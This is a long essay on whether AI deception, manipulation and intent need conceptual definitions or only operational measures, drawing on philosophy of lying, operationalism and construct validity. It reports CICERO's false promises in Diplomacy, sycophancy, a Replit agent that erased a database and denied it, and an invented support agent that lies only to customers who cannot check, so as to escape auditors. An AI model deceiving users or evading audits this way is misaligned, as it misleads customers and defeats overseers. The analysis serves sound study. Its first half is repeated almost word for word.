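# Whether AI deception, manipulation and intent need definitions or only operational measures

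## The dispute, the terms and a test case

An AI system can leave someone with a false belief in many ways. It can repeat a mistake from its training text, agree with a user who is wrong, bluff at poker, or pass on a misleading line that a company wrote for it. Researchers call only some of these deception, and they disagree about which. They disagree partly because nobody fully understands how the systems work internally, and partly because it is unclear what the word should mean when applied to a machine. People ordinarily accuse someone of deceiving them only if they think the person meant to, and it is unsettled whether a machine must also meet that condition, or what would count as meeting it. "Manipulation" and "intent" raise similar problems, and developers, regulators and courts want to use all three words.

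One response is to study deception without first settling what the word means. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) took roughly this approach in *AI Deception*, a survey of AI systems that had learned to mislead people. They described their interest as "ultimately more behavioral than philosophical" and wrote that definitional debates "will provide little comfort" if AI behaviour undermines trust and spreads false beliefs across society. Under their working definition, an AI system deceives when it systematically induces false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true.

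The survey's main example is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England that it would defend England there, and reported back to Germany once England believed the promise. The survey also covers milder cases, such as chatbots that tend to agree with users (sycophancy) or that repeat common misconceptions, like the claim that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis.

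In an appendix, Park and colleagues address the objection that deceiving someone involves wanting them to believe something false, and that AI systems may not want or believe anything. They reply that risk depends on whether a speaker is aiming at the truth or at something else, so their definition does not strictly require a goal of producing false beliefs. It requires only that the false beliefs be regularly related to some outcome that figures in the system's training or functioning. CICERO's false promises, for example, helped it win and are hard to attribute to coincidence. Park and colleagues also reject the defense that a language model only plays roles or only predicts the next word, since a system can take on a deceptive role, and some predicted words mislead while others inform. They see good arguments that current systems have beliefs and goals, but they don't want the response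 to the threat to depend on those arguments being settled first.

This is sensible as triage, but it leaves the conceptual question open. Someone still has to decide which outcome a system is promoting, which is close to asking about its goals. Park and colleagues also say that the test is whether people would class the behaviour as deceptive in a human, which relies entirely on the everyday concept. Some items on their own list fit this test badly. For example, people would call someone who sincerely repeats the story about knuckles mistaken rather than deceptive. Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (2026) argues more generally that behavioural definitions do not consistently separate deception from mere error.

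### The words and the minds behind them

Deception, in the broadest sense, is causing or maintaining a false belief in someone. Whether the deceiver must intend to do so is part of the dispute. Lying is usually defined more narrowly, as saying what one believes to be false in order to be believed, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) notes that no definition of lying is universally accepted. A person can therefore deceive without lying, by saying something true but misleading. Manipulation is influence on someone's choices that is neither plain rational persuasion nor open coercion, though its exact boundary is disputed. To intend an outcome is to act in order to bring it about. A driver who takes the motorway home intends to get home, while the wear on her tyres is only a side effect.

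The terms "lying" and "intent" refer to states of mind, and on many accounts "deception" and "manipulation" do too. We routinely attribute such states to other people without much theory. But philosophers and computer scientists dispute whether large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have them at all.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, divide the field into inflationists, who accept at least some talk of minds in language models, and deflationists, who reject all of it. Deflationists often point to odd failures. A model that discusses arithmetic fluently may miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", which they take as a sign that the fluency is shallow. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the model receives words in chunks of several letters and has no direct access to the letters, so the mistake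 is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Humans have predictable blind spots too. Many people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark will answer without noticing that it was Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that everyday practice gives some defeasible ground for crediting language models with beliefs and desires, and much less for crediting them with consciousness.

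Others stop short of that. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), find strong evidence that language models represent the world internally. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then trained a separate classifier to predict the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The classifier was wrong on only 1.7% of squares. But beliefs, desires and intentions also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein call the data on those inconclusive. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more sceptical, and finds no strong evidence of genuine intentionality or agency of the kind people attribute to these systems.

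Part of the question can now be tested. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. They made 16 different requests about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet at stated odds. If a model behaves as though it holds a belief, a single hidden number for each case, representing its degree of confidence, should be enough to predict answers that the researchers held back. It was enough for the most capable models, for which the predictions ranked the held-back answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

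Smolin and Wilder deliberately leave open whether this is what belief really is. The tasks are also limited as evidence about deception, because none of them gave the model a reason to mislead its questioner, and a would-be deceiver's statements should differ from its beliefs. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), an agent deceives only if it misleads another while privately keeping an accurate representation of how things are. This is hard to establish for a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it.

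### Analysis, surveys and measurement

Philosophers have long examined disputed words through classical analysis, which goes back at least to Plato's dialogues. Someone proposes conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for a concept, and others look for counterexamples. The standard modern example concerns the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. A man glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, yet most philosophers deny that he knows the time, so the definition needs repair. The method takes few resources and is very good at exposing hidden assumptions, but it relies on judgments about cases, usually the philosopher's own.

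The second approach, experimental philosophy, arose in the early 2000s in response to that last feature. The philosopher Frank Jackson had argued in 1998 that folk concepts, meaning concepts as ordinary speakers use them, show up in people's intuitions about cases, and that what those intuitions are is an empirical matter. He thought it was generally enough to consult oneself or try a case on one's students. Experimental philosophers want a stricter method. As Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026) explain in *Experimental Philosophy*, experimenters give short stories, called vignettes, to samples of people who answer independently, and then analyse the replies statistically. An early target was the claim that ordinary people think free will is impossible if everything we do is causally determined. A 2006 study suggested that most people don't think this. A year later, another team found that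 the answer depended on how the case was described, since people excused an agent when a determined world was described abstractly but blamed him when it was described concretely. Such results are useful, but they give some reason to doubt that a survey can supply a definition. Kauppinen, in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*, argues that the whole programme rests on a mistake about how people's concepts relate to what they say when asked.

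The measuring approach comes from physics. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, produced pressures so high that every existing gauge failed, and he had to wonder what "pressure" meant when nobody could measure it. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) answered that a concept "is synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". Length, for example, is what you get by laying a rod end to end along an object. Psychologists eagerly adopted this idea. Edward Tolman, who studied rats, could treat hunger as time since the last feeding and run experiments without settling what hunger feels like. An operational definition of AI deception also specifies a procedure, such as a set of prompts and a scoring rule, and defines the amount of deception as the resulting score.

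Bridgman recognized that, by his principle, the astronomer's "length" is a different concept from the surveyor's, because astronomers cannot lay rods to a star and must use other operations. He allowed one name for both only where the procedures overlap and give the same numbers. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought this would split science into endlessly many concepts of length and temperature, when the aim was to connect things under a few. Donald Gillies added that if the procedure defines the concept, the procedure is automatically valid and nobody can sensibly ask whether it is a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) connects this point with later psychology. Two laboratories with different deception tests would then be measuring different things, and neither could be wrong. They could still apply Bridgman's overlap condition by checking whether their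 tests agree on the systems to which both apply.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out psychology's own solution in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They observed that a researcher who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues will not accept hours since feeding as equivalent, because that figure ignores how much energy the animal has spent. Hunger in this sense is a construct, an attribute that a test is supposed to reflect but does not define. Construct validity is the degree to which the test reflects it. Testers establish this by predicting what the construct should and should not correlate with, then checking those predictions. Suppose students' scores on a test correlate with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This alone does not show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, but that interpretation becomes reasonable if the scores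 also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and do not correlate with social class or career ambitions. By the same reasoning, a deception score should rise when misleading someone brings an advantage, but not merely because a model knows less.

Researchers still have to define their terms. Cronbach and Meehl warn that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that persuades the second that a test works will persuade the first that it doesn't. The same problem arises if one researcher counts only intentional deception and another also counts deception without intent. AI researchers have often failed to define their terms. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the AI benchmarks in one review rested on contested definitions or none at all, and nearly half had no reported argument or evidence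 that they measured what they were named for.

A fourth option, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, lies between analysing a concept and simply measuring something. It replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose. Carnap judged the replacement by its exactness, its similarity to the original, its fruitfulness and, last, its simplicity, all of them matters of degree. Similarity can be given up for a more fruitful concept, as when biologists stopped counting whales as fish. One concept can also have several good replacements. When scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, Carnap found, they can mean either that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence, so that P(H|E) passes some threshold, or that the evidence has made it more probable than before, so that P(H|E) is greater than P(H). Confusing the two meanings leads to the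 absurd result that every statement confirms every other.

Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a concept changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement, Carnap answered that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once the language improves. I would hesitate to say that of deception if the readers were customers or jurors, because they will take the word in its ordinary sense even when a laboratory reports little "deception" in its own exact sense.

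## The dispute, the terms and a test case

An AI system can give someone a false belief by repeating a mistake from the text it learned from, agreeing with a user who is wrong, bluffing at poker, or passing on a misleading line that a company wrote for it. Researchers disagree about which of these count as deception. They disagree partly about the systems, whose inner workings nobody fully understands, and partly about what the word means. People ordinarily accuse someone of deceiving them only if they think the person meant to, and it is unclear whether that condition should apply to a machine, or what would satisfy it if it did. "Manipulation" and "intent" raise the same problems, and developers, regulators and courts want to use all three words.

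One response is to study the behaviour without settling what "deception" means. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) took roughly this approach in *AI Deception*, a survey of AI systems that had learned to mislead people. They called their interest "ultimately more behavioral than philosophical" and wrote that definitional debates "will provide little comfort" if AI behaviour undermines trust and spreads false beliefs across society. On their working definition, an AI system deceives when it systematically induces false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than saying what is true.

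The survey's most detailed example is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England that it would defend England there, and reported back to Germany once England believed the promise. The survey also covers milder cases. Chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, which researchers call sycophancy, and they repeat common misconceptions, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis.

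In an appendix, Park and colleagues address the objection that deceiving someone involves wanting them to believe something false, and that AI systems may not want or believe anything. They answer that the risk depends on whether a speaker is aiming at the truth or at something else, so their definition does not strictly require a goal of producing false beliefs. It requires only that the false beliefs be regularly related to some outcome that figures in the system's training or functioning. CICERO's false promises, for example, helped it win and are hard to explain as coincidence. Park and colleagues also reject the reply that a language model only plays roles or only predicts the next word, because a system can take on a deceptive role, and some predicted words mislead while others inform. They do see good arguments that current systems have beliefs and goals, but they don't want the response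 to the threat of AI deception to wait until those arguments are settled.

This is sensible as triage, but it doesn't remove the conceptual question. Someone still has to decide which outcome a system is promoting, which is close to asking about its goals. Park and colleagues also propose asking whether people would class the behaviour as deceptive in a human, a test that relies entirely on the everyday concept. Some of their own examples fit this test badly. People would call someone who sincerely repeats the story about knuckles mistaken rather than deceptive. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, argues more generally that behavioural definitions do not consistently separate deception from mere error.

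### The words and the minds behind them

Deception, in the broadest sense, is causing or maintaining a false belief in someone; whether the deceiver must intend it is part of the dispute. Lying is narrower. On the usual account, a liar says what she believes to be false so that someone else will believe it, so a person who says something true but misleading can deceive without lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) notes that no definition of lying is universally accepted. Manipulation is influence on someone's choices that is neither plain rational persuasion nor open coercion, though people dispute its exact boundary. To intend an outcome is to act in order to bring it about. A driver who takes the motorway home intends to get home, while the wear on her tyres is only a side effect.

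Lying and intent refer to states of mind, and on many accounts deception and manipulation do too. People routinely attribute such states to each other without much theory, but philosophers and computer scientists dispute whether large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have them at all.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) divide the field into inflationists, who accept at least some claims that language models have mental states, and deflationists, who reject them all. Deflationists often point to odd failures, such as a model that converses fluently but miscounts the letter "r" in "strawberry", which suggests that the fluency is shallow. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the model receives words in chunks of several letters and has no direct access to individual letters, so the mistake is more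 like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Humans have predictable blind spots too. Many people, asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, answer without noticing that it was Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that everyday practice gives some defeasible ground for crediting language models with beliefs and desires, but that crediting them with consciousness calls for much more caution.

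Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find strong evidence that language models represent the world internally. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then trained separate classifiers to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The classifiers had an error rate of only 1.7%. But beliefs, desires and intentions also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein call the data on those dispositions inconclusive. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have genuine intentionality or the forms of agency that people attribute to them.

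Researchers can now also test part of the question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who the werewolf is in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They made 16 different requests about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet at stated odds. If a model behaves as though it holds a belief, a single hidden number for its confidence in each case should be enough to predict answers that the researchers held back. This was true of the most capable models, for which the predictions ranked the held-back answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

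Smolin and Wilder deliberately leave open whether this is what belief really is. The tasks also leave a gap for deception, because none of them gave the model a reason to mislead its questioner, and we should expect a would-be deceiver's statements to differ from its beliefs. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), an agent deceives only if it misleads another while privately keeping an accurate representation of how things are. This is hard to establish for a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it.

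### Analysis, surveys and measurement

Philosophers have analyzed disputed words in the same way since at least Plato's dialogues. In this method, called classical analysis, someone proposes conditions meant to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient for a concept, and others look for counterexamples. The standard modern example tests the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. A man glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, but most philosophers deny that he knows the time, so the definition needs repair. The method takes little effort and is very good at exposing hidden assumptions, but it relies on judgments about cases, usually the philosopher's own.

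That last feature helped to provoke experimental philosophy, which took shape in the early 2000s. The philosopher Frank Jackson had argued in 1998 that folk concepts, meaning concepts as ordinary speakers use them, show up in people's intuitions about cases, and that finding out what those intuitions are is an empirical matter. He thought philosophers could generally do this by consulting their own intuitions or trying a case on their students. Experimental philosophers want a stricter method, so they give short stories, called vignettes, to samples of people who answer independently, and analyse the replies statistically (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen 2026, *Experimental Philosophy*). An early target was the claim that ordinary people think free will is impossible if prior causes determine everything we do. A 2006 study suggested that people tend not to think this. In 2007 another team found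 that the answer depended on how the case was presented, since people held an agent responsible when they read a concrete story but not when they read an abstract description. Such results are useful, but a little worrying for anyone who hopes to derive a definition from a survey. Kauppinen, in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*, makes the more basic objection that the programme misunderstands how people's concepts relate to what they say.

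The measuring approach comes from physics. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, produced pressures so high that every existing gauge failed, and he had to wonder what "pressure" meant where nobody could measure it. Bridgman (1927) answered in *The Logic of Modern Physics* that a concept "is synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". On this view, length is what you get by laying a rod end to end along an object. Some psychologists adopted this idea eagerly. Edward Tolman, who studied rats, could treat hunger as time since the last feeding and run experiments without settling what hunger feels like. An operational definition of AI deception likewise specifies a procedure, such as a set of prompts and a scoring rule, and treats the score as the amount of deception.

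Bridgman himself recognized that his principle makes the astronomer's "length" a different concept from the surveyor's, because astronomers cannot lay rods to a star and must use other operations. He allowed one name for both only where the procedures overlap and give the same numbers. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought this would split science into endlessly many concepts of length and temperature, when the aim was a simple and unified account. Donald Gillies argued, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains, that if a procedure defines a concept, the procedure is valid by definition and nobody can sensibly ask whether it is a good one. Two laboratories with different deception tests would then be measuring different things, and neither could be wrong. Under Bridgman's overlap condition, they could still check whether their tests agree on the systems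 to which both apply.

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave psychologists a way to evaluate tests of attributes that no single measure defines. They observed that a researcher who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues will not accept hours since feeding as equivalent, because that figure ignores how much energy the animal has spent. Hunger in this sense is a construct, and a test's construct validity is the degree to which it reflects the construct it is meant to measure. Testers establish this by predicting what the construct should and should not correlate with, then checking. For example, scores on a test might correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That alone does not show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, but the interpretation becomes reasonable if the scores also correlate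 with friends' ratings of tenseness and do not correlate with social class or career aims. By the same reasoning, a deception score should rise when misleading someone is advantageous, but not merely because a model has less knowledge.

Researchers still need to define their terms. Cronbach and Meehl warn that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test works will convince the first that it doesn't. The same problem arises if researchers disagree about whether "deception" requires intent. AI researchers have often skipped defining their terms. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the AI benchmarks in one review rested on contested definitions or none, and nearly half came without any reported argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure.

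Explication, a term from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, is an option between analysing a concept and simply measuring something. It replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose. Carnap judged the replacement by how exact it is, how similar to the original, how fruitful and, last, how simple. A good replacement can differ from the original. Common sense once counted whales as fish, and biologists improved the concept by excluding them. One concept can also have several good replacements. Carnap found two meanings in scientists' claim that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis. It can mean that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence, so that P(H|E) passes some threshold, or that the evidence has made the hypothesis more probable than before, so that P(H|E) is greater than P(H). Conflating the two can lead to the absurd result that every statement confirms every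 other.

Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a concept only changes the subject and leaves the philosophical problem unsolved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement, Carnap answered that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once the language improves. That answer is less reassuring when a laboratory reports little "deception" in its own exact sense to customers or jurors, who will understand the word in its ordinary sense.

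### The refund case

An invented case helps make these disagreements concrete. A customer asks an online shop about a refund, and the shop's AI support agent replies, "Your refund has been sent." No refund has been sent. The case has four versions.

- ERROR: the agent's database wrongly lists the refund as paid.
- HABIT: training rewarded reassuring wording, and the agent produces it whatever the records show.
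- ROLE: the operator, meaning the company that runs the agent, scripted the line.
- STRATEGY: the agent sends the message only to customers who cannot check.

In all four stories, the customer reads the same sentence and forms the same false belief. *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce* describes an everyday counterpart to ERROR, in which a shopping chatbot confirmed an expired discount because the merchant had not updated its knowledge base. Other real cases are harder to classify. *Would AI Lie to You?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that a Replit coding agent erased a live database and then denied it. The denial alone is not enough to tell which of the four stories applies.

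Park and colleagues' definition excludes ERROR, because the faulty database serves no further outcome. It includes STRATEGY, and also HABIT if the false message is a means of pleasing customers. It presumably includes ROLE too, given what they say about deceptive roles, though most people would attribute the deception to the operator. Someone who requires an intention to mislead will probably exclude HABIT, and will want to know whether the agent in STRATEGY aims to give the customer a false belief or has merely learned a pattern.

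That last question may have no clear answer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) cautions that where training, prompting or the agent's set-up already supplies an objective that explains the behaviour, the behaviour is not independent evidence that the model has an objective of its own. This plainly applies to HABIT and ROLE, and it could apply to STRATEGY too. Suppose training penalised complaints, and only customers who could check their accounts complained. The agent would learn to mislead only the customers who couldn't, and STRATEGY would be HABIT with a more specific trigger. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, find that the idea of role-play also has many versions, with little clarity about what each one predicts.

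The remedies still differ. The shop can correct a database, developers can change what training rewards, and a regulator can take action against the operator over a script. STRATEGY is harder to detect, because the agent sends the false message only to people who can't check whether the refund went out, and an auditor normally can.

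## Classical analysis of lying, deception and manipulation

"Your refund has been sent" is false in all four versions of the refund case, but that alone does not make it a lie. The definition that most philosophers start from does not even require a lie to be false, as long as the speaker believes that it is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a person lies if and only if she meets four conditions:

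1. She makes a statement.
2. She believes that the statement is false.
3. She makes it to another person.
4. She intends that person to believe that it is true.

A short story by Jean-Paul Sartre shows why the definition depends on what the speaker believes and not on whether the belief is correct. Fascist guards want to know where a prisoner's comrade is hiding. The prisoner thinks the man is with his cousins, so he tells the guards to look in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. On the traditional definition the prisoner lied, although what he said was true. A person who passes on a falsehood that she believes does not lie, so the agent in ERROR did not lie.

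If lying requires a statement, then faking a limp, wearing a wedding ring while unmarried and most silences are not lies. Some silences can still count, because people can agree to treat silence as an answer. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror kept his hand down when the court questioned the panel. The law treated this as answering "no", and he was guilty of perjury.

The addressee requirement has odder results. Two criminals who discuss a fictitious delivery because they know the FBI is listening are not lying to the FBI, because they are not addressing it. But a person can lie to people through a machine, for instance by typing false answers into a bank's cash machine. By the same reasoning, the operator in ROLE lies to the customer through the agent. It is harder to say whether the agent itself lies in HABIT or STRATEGY, because that depends on what it believes and intends,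 if anything.

Some cases have led philosophers to amend the conditions. A crime boss suspects that one of his men is a police informant and tells him, "There are no informants in my organization." The boss doesn't expect the man to believe this, but wants him to think that the boss does. Philosophers who regard this as a lie widen the last condition to include an intention to deceive the hearer about the speaker's own beliefs. Thomas Carson and Seana Shiffrin instead loosen the condition on belief, so that a speaker can also lie by flatly asserting something on which she has no view. That amendment matters for chatbots, which may assert things fluently without having anything that amounts to a belief either way. Such a chatbot cannot lie on the strict definition, but it might lie constantly on the looser one if it also meets the condition about intention.

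### True statements that mislead

John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with Valentino the night before. On the traditional definition of lying, Mary is not lying, because she believes what she says. She is still trying to deceive John, and philosophers call such a statement a palter.

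Not everyone accepts this verdict. Sissela Bok defines a lie as "any intentionally deceptive message that is stated", which covers Mary's answer. Others draw on Paul Grice's account of how speakers in conversation convey more than their words literally mean, and hold that a person lies if she deliberately conveys a falsehood in this way.

Anyone who tests a system for honesty has a practical reason to distinguish lying from misleading, whichever terms they prefer. Suppose a shop's agent answers a customer's question about her refund with "Refunds usually arrive within three days." The sentence can be true, and would then pass a test that compares each statement with the records, even though it leaves the customer wrongly believing that her money is on its way.

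### Bald-faced lies

The most serious challenge to the traditional definition comes from lies told without any apparent intent to deceive. In Carson's example, a dean catches a student cheating in an exam. The student knows that the dean knows he cheated, but he also knows that the dean never punishes anyone who doesn't confess, so he says, "I didn't cheat." In a similar example, a frightened witness denies in court what everyone present knows he saw. Neither speaker seems to intend anyone to believe him, but most people, including most participants in surveys, say that both are lying.

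Philosophers who conclude that lying does not require an intention to deceive need another way to separate lies from jokes and irony, which also involve saying what one doesn't believe. Carson holds that the liar guarantees that her statement is true. Andreas Stokke holds that she proposes to add it to the common ground, meaning the things that everyone in a conversation accepts for its purposes. The student seems to propose this, whereas someone speaking ironically does not.

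One difficulty for Stokke's idea is that people can accept a description in conversation as a convenient pretence. Two guests at a party may talk about "the man drinking a martini" when both know that his glass contains something else. If common ground can include such pretences, adding to it seems too weak to count as assertion. If it can't, it is no longer clear that the student expects to add anything to it.

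Other philosophers keep the intention to deceive as a requirement for lying and deny that these speakers lie. Jessica Keiser argues that the witness is making a move in a courtroom game with its own rules, not asserting anything in a genuine conversation. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska (2023), in *Don't be deceived*, object that perjury requires an assertion, so on Keiser's view it is unclear whether the witness could be charged with it. They also point out that many ordinary exchanges, such as buying things or asking for directions, follow scripts, so few conversations would be genuine if a script were enough to turn a conversation into a game.

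Their own solution is that bald-faced lies of this kind do aim to deceive a hearer, and that the hearer is an institution. The witness knows that he can't persuade the judges, but he wants the court to accept his statement and put it on the record. The student similarly faces a dean who represents a department. This view preserves both the traditional definition and the intuition that these speakers are lying.

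This is an attractive account of the courtroom, where the record has consequences whatever the people in the room think. It is also useful elsewhere. A support agent that records a refund as paid, when the customer can see that it wasn't, may fool neither the customer nor any employee and still corrupt the shop's accounts. The drawback is that the account requires an institution to believe, or do something close to believing, what none of its members believes.

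Bald-faced lies told outside an institution need a separate explanation, and Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska treat them as irrational attempts to deceive. In an example from Daniel Harris, however, Bob has agreed to mow the lawn at 2 p.m. and is still playing a video game at 2:05. When Ann asks him the time, he says it is about 1:45, although both of them plainly know it is later. Harris stipulates that Bob is not making even an irrational attempt to deceive Ann, and thinks Bob is indirectly telling her that he won't start mowing yet. Anyone who still thinks Bob is lying has a counterexample to the traditional definition, which requires an intent to deceive.

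### Deceiving without meaning to

Deceiving is traditionally defined as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Deceiving requires success, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. It does not require a statement. In Immanuel Kant's example, a man packs his bags as if for a journey in order to catch a thief.

Philosophers disagree about whether deception must be intentional. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks the talk is about C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers hold that Steffi has inadvertently deceived him. Many others say she has only misled him, and use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent.

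Alfred Mele defended the broader use by appealing to ordinary English. People say "Unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car", where "deceived" means "mistaken", so it seems that deceiving someone can simply mean causing them to be mistaken. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) rejects the inference. Misperceiving and miscalculating also cause false beliefs, and neither is the same as deceiving. If the broader use were right, both the agent in ERROR and the faulty database would deceive the customer.

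The encyclopedia also discusses cases in which no one gains a new false belief. A person can deceive someone by keeping an existing false belief alive, and most philosophers who discuss the point accept adding this to the definition of deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan went much further. They counted it as deception to hide part of a newspaper so that someone doesn't learn of an earthquake, and even to let a false belief continue, as when adults don't correct a child who believes in Santa Claus. Critics reply that keeping people ignorant differs from deceiving them. Someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is, for example, doesn't have a false belief about it, unlike someone who thinks it is Riga.

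Suppose that, in the refund case, the shop's staff discover the database error and decide to tell nobody. Customers who have already read the message continue to believe it. On Chisholm and Feehan's view, the shop is now deceiving them by omission, even if its agent has never deceived them. The critics' reply is less persuasive here, because these customers are mistaken as well as uninformed.

How the false belief is caused also matters. If Andrew operates on Ben's brain to make him believe that there are vampires in England, he has intentionally given Ben a false belief, but it sounds wrong to say that he has deceived him. The word "deceived" does fit if Andrew instead convinces Ben with a book that purports to prove that vampires live in England. Some philosophers therefore add that the deceiver must cause the belief by producing evidence.

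### Functions in place of intentions

Intention seems necessary to separate deception from error, but requiring it creates a problem with animals. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come to them. Biologists call this deception without supposing that fireflies have intentions. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, present the problem as a dilemma, since a definition that omits intentions doesn't distinguish deception from error, while one that includes them excludes the fireflies' behavior.

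Biologists had already tried to escape by replacing the deceiver's intentions with its interests. Brian Skyrms gave this idea a mathematical form. He measured the information that a signal *m* carries about a state of the world *q* by how much the signal changes the probability of that state:

I(m, q) = log₂ [ P(q | m) / P(q) ]

Suppose the chance that a willing *Photinus* female is in the grass below is 20% before the flash and 80% after it. This fourfold increase means the signal carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information in favour of that state. If the sender is actually a *Photuris*, the signal has made a false state more probable, and Skyrms says it carries misinformation. On his account, as Artiga and Paternotte reconstruct it, a signal is deceptive if it carries misinformation and if senders systematically benefit, and receivers systematically lose, from signals of that type. A monkey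 that mistakes a shadow for a leopard and gives the alarm also spreads misinformation, but the alarm isn't deceptive on this account because the monkey doesn't systematically benefit from such mistakes.

Artiga and Paternotte think this definition is too narrow in two ways. First, some deception involves no signal in the biologists' sense. Certain passion flowers grow structures that look like butterfly eggs, and butterflies whose larvae would eat the plant avoid them. The butterflies never evolved a response to fake eggs, so the fakes are not signals. Second, deception doesn't have to benefit the deceiver or harm the deceived. A comforting falsehood told to a dying friend may do neither, but it is still deception.

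Their alternative defines a deceptive state as one that has the function of causing misinformation in others. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* extends this to human behaviour, arguing that it is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead, whether or not the person intends to.

In the technical sense used here, the function of a trait or behaviour is whatever it did in the past that explains why it spread or persisted where its rivals did not. For example, zebra stripes have the function of deterring biting flies if striped zebras left more offspring because their stripes deterred flies. The definition also covers things that persist without reproducing, such as connections in the brain that survive because they worked better than their neighbours.

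A function also differs from the benefits that follow from it. When the western hog-nosed snake plays dead, predators take it for dead and leave it alone. The function of playing dead is to mislead predators, and the benefit is that the snake survives. Similarly, a salesman may have picked up a sales pitch because it sells, and may think only about the sale. If the pitch sells because it misleads customers, then on the functional analysis he deceives them, even if he never intended to.

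On this analysis, whether the false message in HABIT has the function of misleading depends on why training rewarded the agent's reassuring wording. If customers rated reassuring replies highly because they believed them, the message persisted because it misled people, and misleading is its function. If raters instead rewarded a warm tone, and would have done so whether or not anyone believed the message, then misleading people did not help the wording persist, and the customer's false belief is only a by-product. The agent says the same thing in both cases, so an investigator would have to examine how the training worked.

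The account has difficulty with a child's first lie and with a trick that an AI system works out mid-task, because neither has a history of success. A defender can reply that both belong to a broader kind of behaviour that does have such a history, but must then say how broad that kind is, and whether the cases count as deception may depend on the answer. The account also implies that a snake playing dead deceives a passing hiker who was never a threat to it, because its behaviour still has the function of misleading. That result is tolerable, though not obvious. Traditionalists will care most about the objection that the salesman who means no harm sounds more like someone who misleads people than someone who deceives them. Artiga and Paternotte hold that a definition should, other things being equal, attribute deception where science and common sense do, and science and common sense may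 disagree about the salesman.

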